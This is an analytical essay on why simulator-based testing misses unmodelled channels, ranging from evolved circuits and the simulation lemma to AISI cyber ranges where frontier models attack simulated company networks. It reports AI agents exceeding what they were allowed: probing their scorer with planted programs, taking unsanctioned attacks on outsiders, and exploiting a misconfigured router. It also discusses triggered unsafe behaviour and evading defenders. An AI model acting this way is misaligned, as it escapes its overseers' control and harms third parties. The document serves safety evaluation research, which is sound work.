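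Suppose a tester wants to know whether a smart card keeps its secret key safe. The tester's model includes the data that the card's program stores but not the power the card draws. In world A, the card draws constant power. In world B, its power varies with the key, so a thief with a meter could read the key. The tester searches for attacks in a simulator of the program's arithmetic, where each candidate attack is a series of messages to the card.

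1. The first attack gets the same score in both worlds, because neither $g_A$ nor $g_B$ plays any part in the simulation.
2. The search chooses its next attack using the results so far and perhaps some random numbers. These are the same in both worlds, so the next attack and its score are also the same.
3. This continues for as long as the search runs. After a billion attacks, the two records are still identical.
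4. The tester bases the verdict on the record, so the verdict is the same in both worlds. It is right about one card and wrong about the other.

Guessing doesn't help either. If the tester declares the card safe with probability $p$, the verdict is wrong with probability $1-p$ in world A and $p$ in world B, and at least one of these probabilities is 50% or more.

The argument leaves open which world is real and how likely each one is. A tester who has measured the card's power may have good reason to believe in world A, but that reason comes from the meter, not the simulator.

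Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves a general version for evaluators of AI systems. If an evaluator cannot tell two inputs apart, anything it works out from them, including a verdict, is the same for both. Mahran concludes that trying harder to draw out the system's abilities does not extend what the evaluator can certify, but making finer distinctions does. For the smart card, that means adding a power meter. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that tests remain informative within these limits but support narrower claims than people often draw from them.

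An omitted channel is also different from a rare event. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies AI models that behave unsafely only on certain trigger inputs. The hidden variable there is inside the model and not in the world, but the proof also compares two cases that look nearly the same to a tester. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of triggers among test inputs, $\delta$ their larger share in actual use, and $L$ the difference in average loss between triggers and other inputs. Any method of estimating the risk in use from $n$ random tests has, in the worst case, an expected error of at least

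$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If one test input in a thousand is a trigger, the factor $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ falls to about 0.37 after 1,000 tests and to 0.00005 after 10,000, so running more tests removes this obstacle. More tests don't help if the test inputs contain no triggers, because the factor then stays at 1.

### Three ways to miss a strategy

A simulator may have no way to represent an action, such as sweeping the pieces off a chessboard that exists only as data. Taylor (2003), in *Sensor Evolution in Artificial Systems*, finds this problem in most artificial evolutionary systems, whose organisms cannot evolve ways of interacting with their environment beyond those the designer provided. More search cannot find the missing action because no candidate in the system can contain it.

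A simulator can also allow an action but leave out its benefit. For example, a trading program might place a large order and cancel it a moment later. This could mislead rival traders in a real market, but it gains the program nothing in a simulated market where nobody reacts. A search may therefore try the trick thousands of times without finding any benefit.

A simulator can include an action and its benefit but leave out the harm. In a simulator without a battery, for example, a violent gait carries no penalty for a robot. If the harmful behaviour also earns the highest score, more search makes the problem worse because it is more likely to find and select that behaviour. The tester can at least see the winning candidate, and someone who knows about batteries might recognise the danger in a replay.

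### A worked example with three kinds of circuit

Layzell's evolved radio is an example of a missing benefit. The example below uses his fitness function, which gives up to 3 points for a steady 25 kHz signal and adds the signal's amplitude in volts. The other numbers are invented. Suppose that a search can produce three kinds of circuit:

- A true oscillator generates a steady 25 kHz wave of 0.10 volts in any room.
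- An amplifier with an aerial generates nothing itself. Near a PC, it picks up a radio signal and amplifies it to 0.05 volts, at a frequency that varies between 24 and 25 kHz and averages 24.5 kHz.
- A dead circuit never produces any output.

The simulator models the transistors and switches perfectly but omits radio waves and noise. In the room with the PC, the aerial design scores 2.94 points for its average frequency. Multiplying by the ratio of its lowest to its highest frequency, 0.96, reduces this to 2.82, and the amplitude adds 0.05.

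| Circuit | Score in the simulator | Score in a room with a PC |
|---|---|---|
| True oscillator | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| Amplifier with an aerial | 0 | 2.87 |
| Dead circuit | 0 | 0 |

Suppose also that one random circuit in 100,000 is an oscillator, one in 10,000 is an aerial design, and the rest are dead. A search that generates circuits at random in the simulator would then produce these results on average:

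| Circuits tried | Oscillators found | Aerial designs generated | Score of each aerial design | Score of each dead circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |

A search of a billion circuits is practically certain to find an oscillator, as intended, while a search of a thousand has about a 1% chance. The larger search also generates about 100,000 aerial designs, but they score the same as nearly a billion dead circuits, so the scores give the tester no reason to look at them.

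An evolutionary algorithm would have the same difficulty. In the real room, a poor aerial that produced a faint signal could outscore a dead circuit, and selection could then improve it step by step. In the simulator, a poor aerial and a finished one both score 0. Adding noise to the simulator would give amplifiers a small score, but an amplifier with an aerial would still tie with the same amplifier without one.

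A random search that tested circuits in the room would take about 10,000 attempts on average to find an aerial design, or 80 seconds at 8 milliseconds per attempt. Adding the PC's signal to the simulator would also let a search find one, since it would raise the score of every aerial design from 0 to 2.87.

The tester might check the simulator by building its ten best circuits. All ten would be oscillators, and all would score 3.10 in the room, just as the simulator predicted. This check would find no error, although the simulator is badly wrong about one circuit in 10,000. (In this room, unlike in the smart card example, an unmodelled variable changes a modelled one, the output voltage. The argument still holds because the simulator gives the same results whether or not there is a PC in the room.)

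### Simulating at a lower physical level

An engineer could reply that this simulator is too coarse. For Bird and Layzell's circuits, a simulator based on the equations of electromagnetic fields could let a search discover the aerial, provided someone included the PC in the simulated room. This is a good reply, because the simulator would then model radio waves, and more search would become useful.

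A logic simulator leaves out voltages, a circuit simulator includes voltages but usually leaves out radio waves, and a field simulator may leave out the heating of the copper. But the engineer cannot keep adding detail until the model includes everything, because the computer running the simulation is part of the world too. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, discuss this problem for any agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Such an agent is smaller than its world, so it cannot store a model of every detail. They add that it might know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions but still be able to work out the consequences only approximately.

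Someone in that position lacks computing power rather than a variable, so a bigger computer would help. Engineers can get close enough to this position for some narrow systems. An isolated circuit in a sealed box has few parts and known materials, and nobody walks past it, so simulating every physical effect that matters may be practical.

### The simulation lemma

The "simulation lemma", a theorem from reinforcement learning, bounds how much a simulator's errors can matter. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) states it for a simulator and a real environment with the same states, actions and discount factor $\gamma$, and with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step.

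The lemma uses two measures of error. The largest error in the expected reward is $\epsilon_R$. For the other, take a state and a policy, and add up the differences between the real and simulated probabilities of every possible next state, ignoring their signs. The largest such total for any state and policy is $\epsilon_T$. Let $V^\pi_s$ be the real expected return of policy $\pi$ starting from state $s$, and $\hat{V}^\pi_s$ its return in the simulator. Then for every state and every policy,

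$$\left|V^\pi_s - \hat{V}^\pi_s\right| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99, so the highest possible return is 100. The simulator gets every reward right but puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next state. Then $\epsilon_T$ is 0.02, because the misplaced 1% counts both where it is missing and where it is extra. The lemma allows an error of up to 99, so the bound is almost useless to the tester.

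Lobel and Parr show that the original bound is too pessimistic because its proof lets the misplaced probability grow beyond 100%. They prove a better one:

$$\left|V^\pi_s - \hat{V}^\pi_s\right| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma\left(1-\epsilon_T/2\right)}.$$

In the same example, this limits the error to 49.7. No smaller limit is possible, because the error reaches 49.7 in the following case. A machine earns 1 point per step. In the simulator, it runs forever and its return is 100. The real machine has a 1% chance of breaking down permanently at each step, so its return is only 50.3.

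The lemma's bound holds for every policy, including one that a search chose for its high simulated score. The best policy in the simulator can therefore fall short of the best real policy by at most twice the bound, however powerful the search. This protects against exploits when $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_T$ are small enough.

However, the errors must be small for every state and action, and a tester can usually compare the simulator with reality only in situations the tested policies reached. In the circuit example, the measured error was zero for all ten oscillators, but the prediction for an aerial design would have been wrong by 2.87 points.

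*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a second version of the lemma that uses the model's average error on the collected data. That average is easier to measure, but the bound gains a term for the difference between the policy under evaluation and the policy that collected the data. An optimizer increases this difference as it changes the policy. Errors also compound over long simulated runs, so some researchers keep their runs to fewer than ten steps.

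If the model omits a variable, the current modelled state and action may also fail to determine the probabilities of what happens next. For example, the same aerial circuit produces 0.05 volts when the PC is on and nothing when it is off. A tester could calculate the worst-case error, but only after realising that the PC matters. The lemma is correct under its assumptions but, like the proofs about seL4, it cannot establish that those assumptions hold.

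### Unawareness in state-space models

Someone looking at another person's simulator can easily split the world into $m$ and $u$, but testers cannot do this completely for their own simulators, because they have already noticed any unmodelled variable they can name. Economists have a similar problem with contracts. When planning to build a house, the economist Oliver Hart did not foresee that city regulations could stop him from putting the driveway where he wanted.

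Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, asked whether the usual formal model of knowledge can describe someone in that position. The model has a set $\Omega$ of possible states of the world. An event $E$ is a set of states, such as all those in which the regulations forbid the driveway. $K(E)$ is the set of states in which the person knows that $E$ has happened, and $U(E)$ is the set in which the person is unaware of $E$. The symbol $\neg$ means "all the other states". They propose three axioms:

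- A person who is unaware of an event does not know it has happened, and does not know that they don't know: $U(E) \subseteq \neg K(E) \cap \neg K(\neg K(E))$.
- Nobody knows that they are unaware of a particular event: $K(U(E)) = \varnothing$.
- A person who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it: $U(E) \subseteq U(U(E))$.

The usual model also assumes "necessitation", $K(\Omega) = \Omega$, which means that a person always knows anything that is true in every state. Together, these assumptions rule out unawareness:

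$$U(E) \subseteq U(U(E)) \subseteq \neg K(\neg K(U(E))) = \neg K(\Omega) = \varnothing.$$

Suppose Hart is unaware of the regulations. He is then also unaware of this unawareness, so he does not know that he does not know of it. But nobody ever knows that they are unaware of a particular event, so "Hart does not know that he is unaware of the regulations" is true in every state. Under necessitation, he knows everything that is true in every state, including this, which is a contradiction. He therefore cannot be unaware of anything. Dekel and colleagues also try replacing necessitation with the assumption that a person who knows one event knows everything it implies. A person who is unaware of even one event then knows nothing.

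The theorem is about how to describe ignorance formally. It does not show that any particular simulator omits something or that testers cannot discover an omission. The argument about the two worlds does not depend on the theorem. Researchers disagree about what to conclude from it. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, offer a more general state-space model in which people can be unaware of things. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, keeps the standard model and revises necessitation, arguing that unawareness itself violates it.

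The theorem is still useful here because it separates unawareness from uncertainty. A tester who assigns a 5% probability to radio interference from a PC is uncertain about it, and can add it to the simulator and run the test again. Before anyone thinks of the interference, the tester's model has no state for it and therefore no probability.

### A state for "something else"

Dekel and colleagues accept that a person can know there is something they are unaware of, though not what it is. A tester might therefore add a catch-all state for "something else". Let $q$ be its probability, $h$ the value of what happens in it, and $S(c)$ candidate $c$'s ordinary score. The new score is

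$$S'(c) = (1-q)\,S(c) + q\,h.$$

If $q$ is 0.1, the oscillator scores $2.79 + 0.1h$, while the aerial design and the dead circuit still tie at $0.1h$, whatever the value of $h$. The order of all the candidates stays the same, so a search that uses the new score will select the same ones. To separate the aerial design from the dead circuit, the tester would have to give them different values of $h$, which requires some idea of how they might behave differently.

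It is also hard to learn whether the catch-all hypothesis, "something else", is true. As Demski and Garrabrant explain, Bayesian reasoning can test a hypothesis only if that hypothesis implies how likely each observation is. "Something else" makes no predictions, so test results have no clear effect on its probability. Demski and Garrabrant also warn that if the true world is not among the hypotheses, the probabilities may never settle and may be unreliable.

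A catch-all can still help a tester decide whether to use a system at all. If an unforeseen event would subtract 50 points, the oscillator's expected value is $2.79 - 5 = -2.21$, so leaving it switched off is better. The tester might also apply a larger penalty to designs unlike anything people have used safely before. This requires no knowledge of the missing channel, though it will also penalise some good designs. The estimate of $q$ has to come from outside the simulator, for instance from how often similar devices have behaved in ways their makers didn't expect. For a standard component with decades of use, that record may be good enough to estimate $q$.

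### Rich domains and unfamiliar strategies

The wiki entry *Rich domain* calls a domain rich, relative to our own intelligence, if it is too large and irregular for us to search for all the best strategies, and if we don't know enough about how it works to easily set absolute limits on what could happen in it. Go, as a data structure, has far too many possible games to search, but its rules guarantee that a player can place a stone only on an empty point. The entry considers it less rich than a real game of tic-tac-toe, which involves a physical board and human players. Faster search can make up for a domain's size, but it cannot establish unknown limits on what could happen there.

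Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* discusses agents whose strategies we cannot predict, usually because they are smarter than we are. A less capable optimizer can also surprise us by searching options that we find hard to explore. Arbital suggests that most stories about surprising algorithms fit this description. Layzell's evolutionary algorithm is one example, since it had no understanding of electronics.

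An agent has "strong" uncontainability if it can use facts we don't know to form strategies that we would not recognise in advance as successful. Suppose someone in the tenth century tried to guess how people would cool their houses a thousand years later. They might suggest building somewhere colder, or diverting a stream through the living room. Even if they happened to draw an exact plan of an air conditioner, they would have no reason to think it would cool anything, because they did not know how pressure affects the temperature of a gas or how electricity can drive a compressor. They could have found out by building it and switching it on, but not by drawing more plans. The simulator that generated 100,000 aerial designs and gave them all zero was limited in a similar way.

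### Channels that known physics limits

We know much more physics than anyone did in the tenth century. *The Triumph and Limitations of Quantum Field Theory*, a 1996 talk, describes quantum field theory as the framework for a theory of all observed forces and says it works over more than 60 orders of magnitude in distance. Any force that physicists have missed is probably too weak or too hard to produce for an ordinary circuit to use.

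Known physics can set limits on a channel, and even show that it is too weak to matter, without anyone listing the ways to use it. Yudkowsky points out that everything in the universe interacts, so that even a pebble thrown on Earth pulls on the Moon, and says that an example of a definitely narrow domain therefore usually has to be imaginary. But a 100-gram pebble accelerates the Moon by only about $4.5 \times 10^{-29}$ metres per second squared, and moving it ten metres changes that figure by roughly one part in 20 million. Arbital also says that this influence does not seem usefully controllable.

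The speed of light sets another limit. During Layzell's 2-millisecond test, a circuit could not have sent a signal to anything more than 300 kilometres away and received a reply, though it could have picked up radio waves already on their way.

Engineers can also close a channel physically, so that the world matches the simulator. Suppose a metal box weakens the PC's signal by a factor of 100,000. The aerial design's output then falls from 0.05 volts to half a microvolt, far below the 10 millivolts that Layzell's frequency converter needs, so the design fails inside the box, as the simulator predicted. The box should also have its own battery, because a mains cable would let in disturbances like the one from the soldering iron.

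For narrow systems like this, known physics is often a good answer to the argument about the two worlds. If no useful amount of radio can reach a circuit, the tester does not need to know every way the circuit could use radio waves. But someone still has to identify the channel or choose a barrier that happens to block it. Rowhammer relied on ordinary electrical effects, and engineers' knowledge of the laws behind them did not protect the memory modules.

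Limits on information work in a similar way. Arbital proposes at least a one-in-three chance that any superintelligence will find strategies we cannot anticipate, unless its options are no more complicated than those of a machine that reports whether a statement follows from the standard axioms of mathematics. The figure is meant to make the claim definite and was not calculated. The exception seems reasonable because such a machine can give only one bit per question, a yes or a no. But if its users can distinguish a thousand response times, each reply can carry any of 2,000 messages, or about 11 bits. Delivering every answer at a fixed time would close the timing channel.

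Physics can limit how much information reaches a person, but we can predict very little from it about what the person will do with that information. Someone who reads a long message might send money, run a program or unlock a door, and no physical law rules these out. A tester can show that a metal box blocks radio waves, but there is no comparable calculation for a channel that leads to people or the internet.

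## What the cases share and how far they carry over to stronger AI

Every exploit in the earlier sections depended on a difference between the tester's model and reality. The optimizers that found these exploits ranged from random mutation to teams of experts, and only some worked with real equipment.

| Case | Optimizer | Scored in reality? | Mismatch | How people noticed | Effect of varying the conditions |
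|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's tone discriminator | Evolutionary algorithm | Yes, on one chip | Unmodelled channel | Thompson disabled cells and moved the circuit | Scoring on four chips gave a sturdier circuit |
| Layzell's radio circuits | Evolutionary algorithm | Yes, on a circuit board | Unmodelled channel | An oscilloscope showed an unsteady output | None reported |
| Simulated creatures | Evolutionary algorithm | No | Simulator artefact | Creatures moved implausibly | None reported; researchers repaired the simulators |
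| GenProg's deleted files | Evolutionary algorithm | Yes, on the computer running the test | Unmodelled channel | Broken programs got perfect scores | None reported |
| Agent in the learned *Doom* | Evolutionary algorithm | No | Simulator artefact | The agent did badly in the real game | Noisier predictions greatly raised the real score |
| Khepera controllers | Evolutionary algorithm | No | Simulator artefact | The real robot failed | Variation between trials gave controllers that transferred |
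| AlphaEvolve's false solutions | Evolutionary algorithm with a language model | No, by a numerical check | Simulator artefact | Some scores were impossible | None reported; stricter checks worked |
| Timing attacks and Rowhammer | Human researchers | Yes, on real machines | Unmodelled channel | Researchers measured the hardware | Random delays only slowed timing attacks |
| OpenAI's agents | AI agents | Score from a harness, feedback from real networks | Unmodelled channel | An alert and the victim's report | Product instructions and software sharply cut the rate in early tests |

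Varying the conditions worked best against artefacts. Using different chips seems to have made the later tone discriminator more robust, but a circuit could still use any physical effect the chips shared.

The circuit experiments are evidence that a search can find effects nobody modelled, but their optimizers were very weak. Thompson's algorithm changed bits at random and had no knowledge of electronics. It succeeded because it measured every candidate on a real chip. A far more capable search in a digital simulator could not have found these effects, since the simulated circuit never distinguished the tones. Longer runs on the chip produced better circuits only because they included more trials.

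The exploits in those experiments therefore arose from the optimizer's contact with reality. The experiments provide little evidence about whether a more intelligent optimizer would find channels that a weaker one misses. Testing that requires keeping the environment fixed and varying the optimizer's intelligence.

### One network, successive models

AISI has done this with The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. An agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. Along the way it must map the network, steal login details, move between machines and figure out how unfamiliar programs work. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

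| Model | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, first result | about 22 | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, later result | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 of 10 |

The figures for the two Claude models at the top come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and announced Mythos Preview in April. GPT-5.5's first success rate comes from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and its average number of steps comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI published the last two results in May.

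With ten runs per model, the difference between three successes and six could easily be due to chance. The rise from 16 steps to 22 is better evidence because it counts partial progress in every run. Models also got further when AISI let them use more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens.

Newer models do not always do better. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The results follow the models' general ability more closely than their release dates.

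A small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise an agent's chance of completing a long path. If an agent completes each step with probability $p$ and cannot retry, its chance of completing all 32 steps is $p^{32}$. A success rate of three in ten then requires $p$ to be about 96.3%, and six in ten requires about 98.4%. These figures are only an illustration, because real agents can retry and some steps are much harder than others.

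The Last Ones cannot show whether stronger models find more channels that testers did not anticipate, because experts designed its vulnerabilities and arranged them into a 32-step chain. A model that completes every step has found what the testers put there. The network also has no active defenders, and an agent is not penalized for setting off an alarm.

### A network with no planted route

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder network without a planted route. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a test of whether models can find an attack path themselves. AISI built the network with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The agents had to obtain the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password. They started with a connection to the network but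 no login details, and AISI told them only the objective.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The five-hour attack reported in many headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) puts the cost of that run at about $50.

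Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the two Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier networks. Thompson's algorithm also learned from trials on a real system, but it could not select trials based on the information they were likely to provide.

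The testers had also misconfigured a router, which let the agents forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network and reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. This was an unmodelled channel in the strict sense, because it existed in the test network but not in the testers' model of it. It remained after five months of design and construction. Zero Energy could contain such a channel because its builders ran actual Windows systems on virtual machines, which brought in all of that software's behaviour, including behaviour they had never listed.

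The mistake makes the result less impressive as a break-in. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's explanation that the models in effect started from "a position of assumed compromise". But GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same opening and never succeeded. All three models got feedback from the same machines in the same environment, so the difference in results is good evidence that a system's strength affects what it achieves once it can interact with something real.

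All three models come from one developer, and the test covered a single small network. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. It also left off one of Windows' built-in protections, used software updates from before September 2026 and had nobody watching for intruders. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, AISI calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models, since bigger budgets or better tools might improve their results. But because of the easier start and the lack of defenders, the findings may overstate how well the models would do against real networks.

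The NCSC is more cautious. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, the agency's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, says the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

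There is less evidence on whether stronger models use unauthorised channels more often when nobody asks them to. The AISI evaluation in which agents attacked outsiders in July covered seven models, and two of them took all 19 unsanctioned actions. In later tests with fully simulated targets, GPT-6 Astra took such actions more often than two older OpenAI models, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The models differ in training as well as ability, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of ability.

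### The dispute over generalisation

According to the safety test objection that Danaher describes, rigorous tests before release should be enough. Yudkowsky and other contributors to Arbital doubt that the results of such tests carry over to a stronger system. The circuit experiments seem to favour Arbital, but a defender of the objection can also cite them.

The exploits were brittle. Thompson's circuit became unreliable when the laboratory cooled, Layzell's receivers needed a nearby PC, and the oscillator that Whitley and colleagues evolved failed on other chips. A stronger AI might recognize that such exploits are a poor basis for a plan that has to work somewhere new, and avoid them.

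Finding the circuits also took experiments, which fits Bird and Layzell's argument about new sensors. Even with the finished tone discriminator to study, Thompson and Layzell could not identify what stored the length of a pulse. Someone who reasoned about the chip without testing it would have had even less chance. Such experiments also take time. Lin and colleagues needed days of testing to find a few bits they could flip in graphics memory, and more intelligence would not make the memory respond faster.

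The sceptic can add that the best-known stories come from collections made by asking for surprising cases, so they don't show how often such exploits happen. Intelligence also does not create exceptions to well-established rules, so no chemist, human or artificial, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions.

A defender of Arbital's position can accept much of this. If finding new effects requires experiments, that limits an AI that only thinks, but a deployed agent gets feedback from reality with every command it runs. OpenAI's agents learned about their scorer by leaving small programs behind and waiting for messages. Such experiments take few resources in software, and many copies of an agent can run them at once.

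An agent can also use effects that others have discovered. Seaborn and Dullien learned of Rowhammer from a published paper and built two working attacks. An AI that has read most of the technical literature could do the same with any effect described there, including effects that a system's designers never considered. Neither the 2026 incidents nor AISI's account of Zero Energy involved an effect unknown to science. Most of the practical danger does not depend on finding new physics, though the sceptics are probably right that this is hard to do by thought alone.

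Brittleness can also be temporary. The first Rowhammer attack on graphics memory worked on only one NVIDIA model, but a year later Lin and colleagues had built a far more powerful version that worked on four. The researchers understood what they had found and could improve it deliberately, whereas Thompson's algorithm could only keep mutating circuits.

An attacker may also need only one success. If an exploit works in 2% of attempts and attempts are independent, a hundred attempts have an 87% chance of at least one success. This assumes that failures have no consequences. If each failure has a 5% chance of alerting someone who stops the attack, the chance of success falls to about 29%, even if the attacker plans more attempts. The "only once" argument therefore depends on how well defenders watch and whether they act. OpenAI staff investigated an alert in June and let the evaluation continue.

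The complaint about selected anecdotes is fair for the older collections but weaker for the recent tests, which report the number of runs. AISI's rate of 8% and Anthropic's of about 0.002% are so far apart, and come from such different conditions, that neither is a sound forecast for another system. But they do show that examples of such behaviour can be found without searching decades of research.

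The two sides disagree most about channels that work through people. Chemistry is well understood, but human psychology is complicated, and methods of manipulation have often surprised their victims. Zero Energy had no real users and AISI kept the internet off, so the results do not bear on this question, and neither do the circuit experiments.

### What trials with weaker systems reveal

Real-world trials leave no channel out, so they avoid the main limitation of a simulator. AISI has also asked models to look for configuration errors in its own cloud systems (*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*). A stronger system could probably find any fault that a weak system finds there, and repairing the fault closes that route to both. Such trials are among the best ways to find what a tester's model omits.

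They expose only what the system under test can reach. The formula from The Last Ones gives a rough idea of how path length affects this:

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing a 5-step path | Chance of completing a 32-step path | Chance of at least one complete 32-step path in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 0.08% | 8% |
| 90% | 59% | 3.4% | 97% |
| 95% | 77% | 19% | over 99.9% |
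| 98% | 90% | 52% | over 99.9% |

In a hundred runs, the system with 80% reliability would almost certainly find a five-step route if it looked for one, and would probably miss the 32-step route. More runs would help, because each has a small chance of finding the longer route. But if the system lacks the knowledge for even one step, it will not find the whole route in any number of runs.

An early obstacle can also hide what a system would do later. Mythos Preview at first failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an attack on an industrial control system. AISI warned that the failure did not show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came first. A newer version completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

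Zero Energy shows how misleading a weaker system's failures can be. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have seen a carefully designed network withstand every attack. Thousands more failures by that model would have put a tight upper bound on its own success rate, but would have been almost no evidence about GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded in 11 out of 11 attempts.

Results like these go out of date quickly. AISI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the leading closed models by four to seven months in cyber ability. Haigh advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably obsolete, even if their networks have not changed since.

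Testers can learn more from a weaker system by helping it past the steps it cannot do. AISI plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, so that testers can see what an agent would do inside even if it cannot break in. Testers could also supply a password, a working tool or a description of a known hardware fault. This help lets a trial cover longer plans than the system could manage alone, but testers cannot help with a step that depends on something they do not know either.
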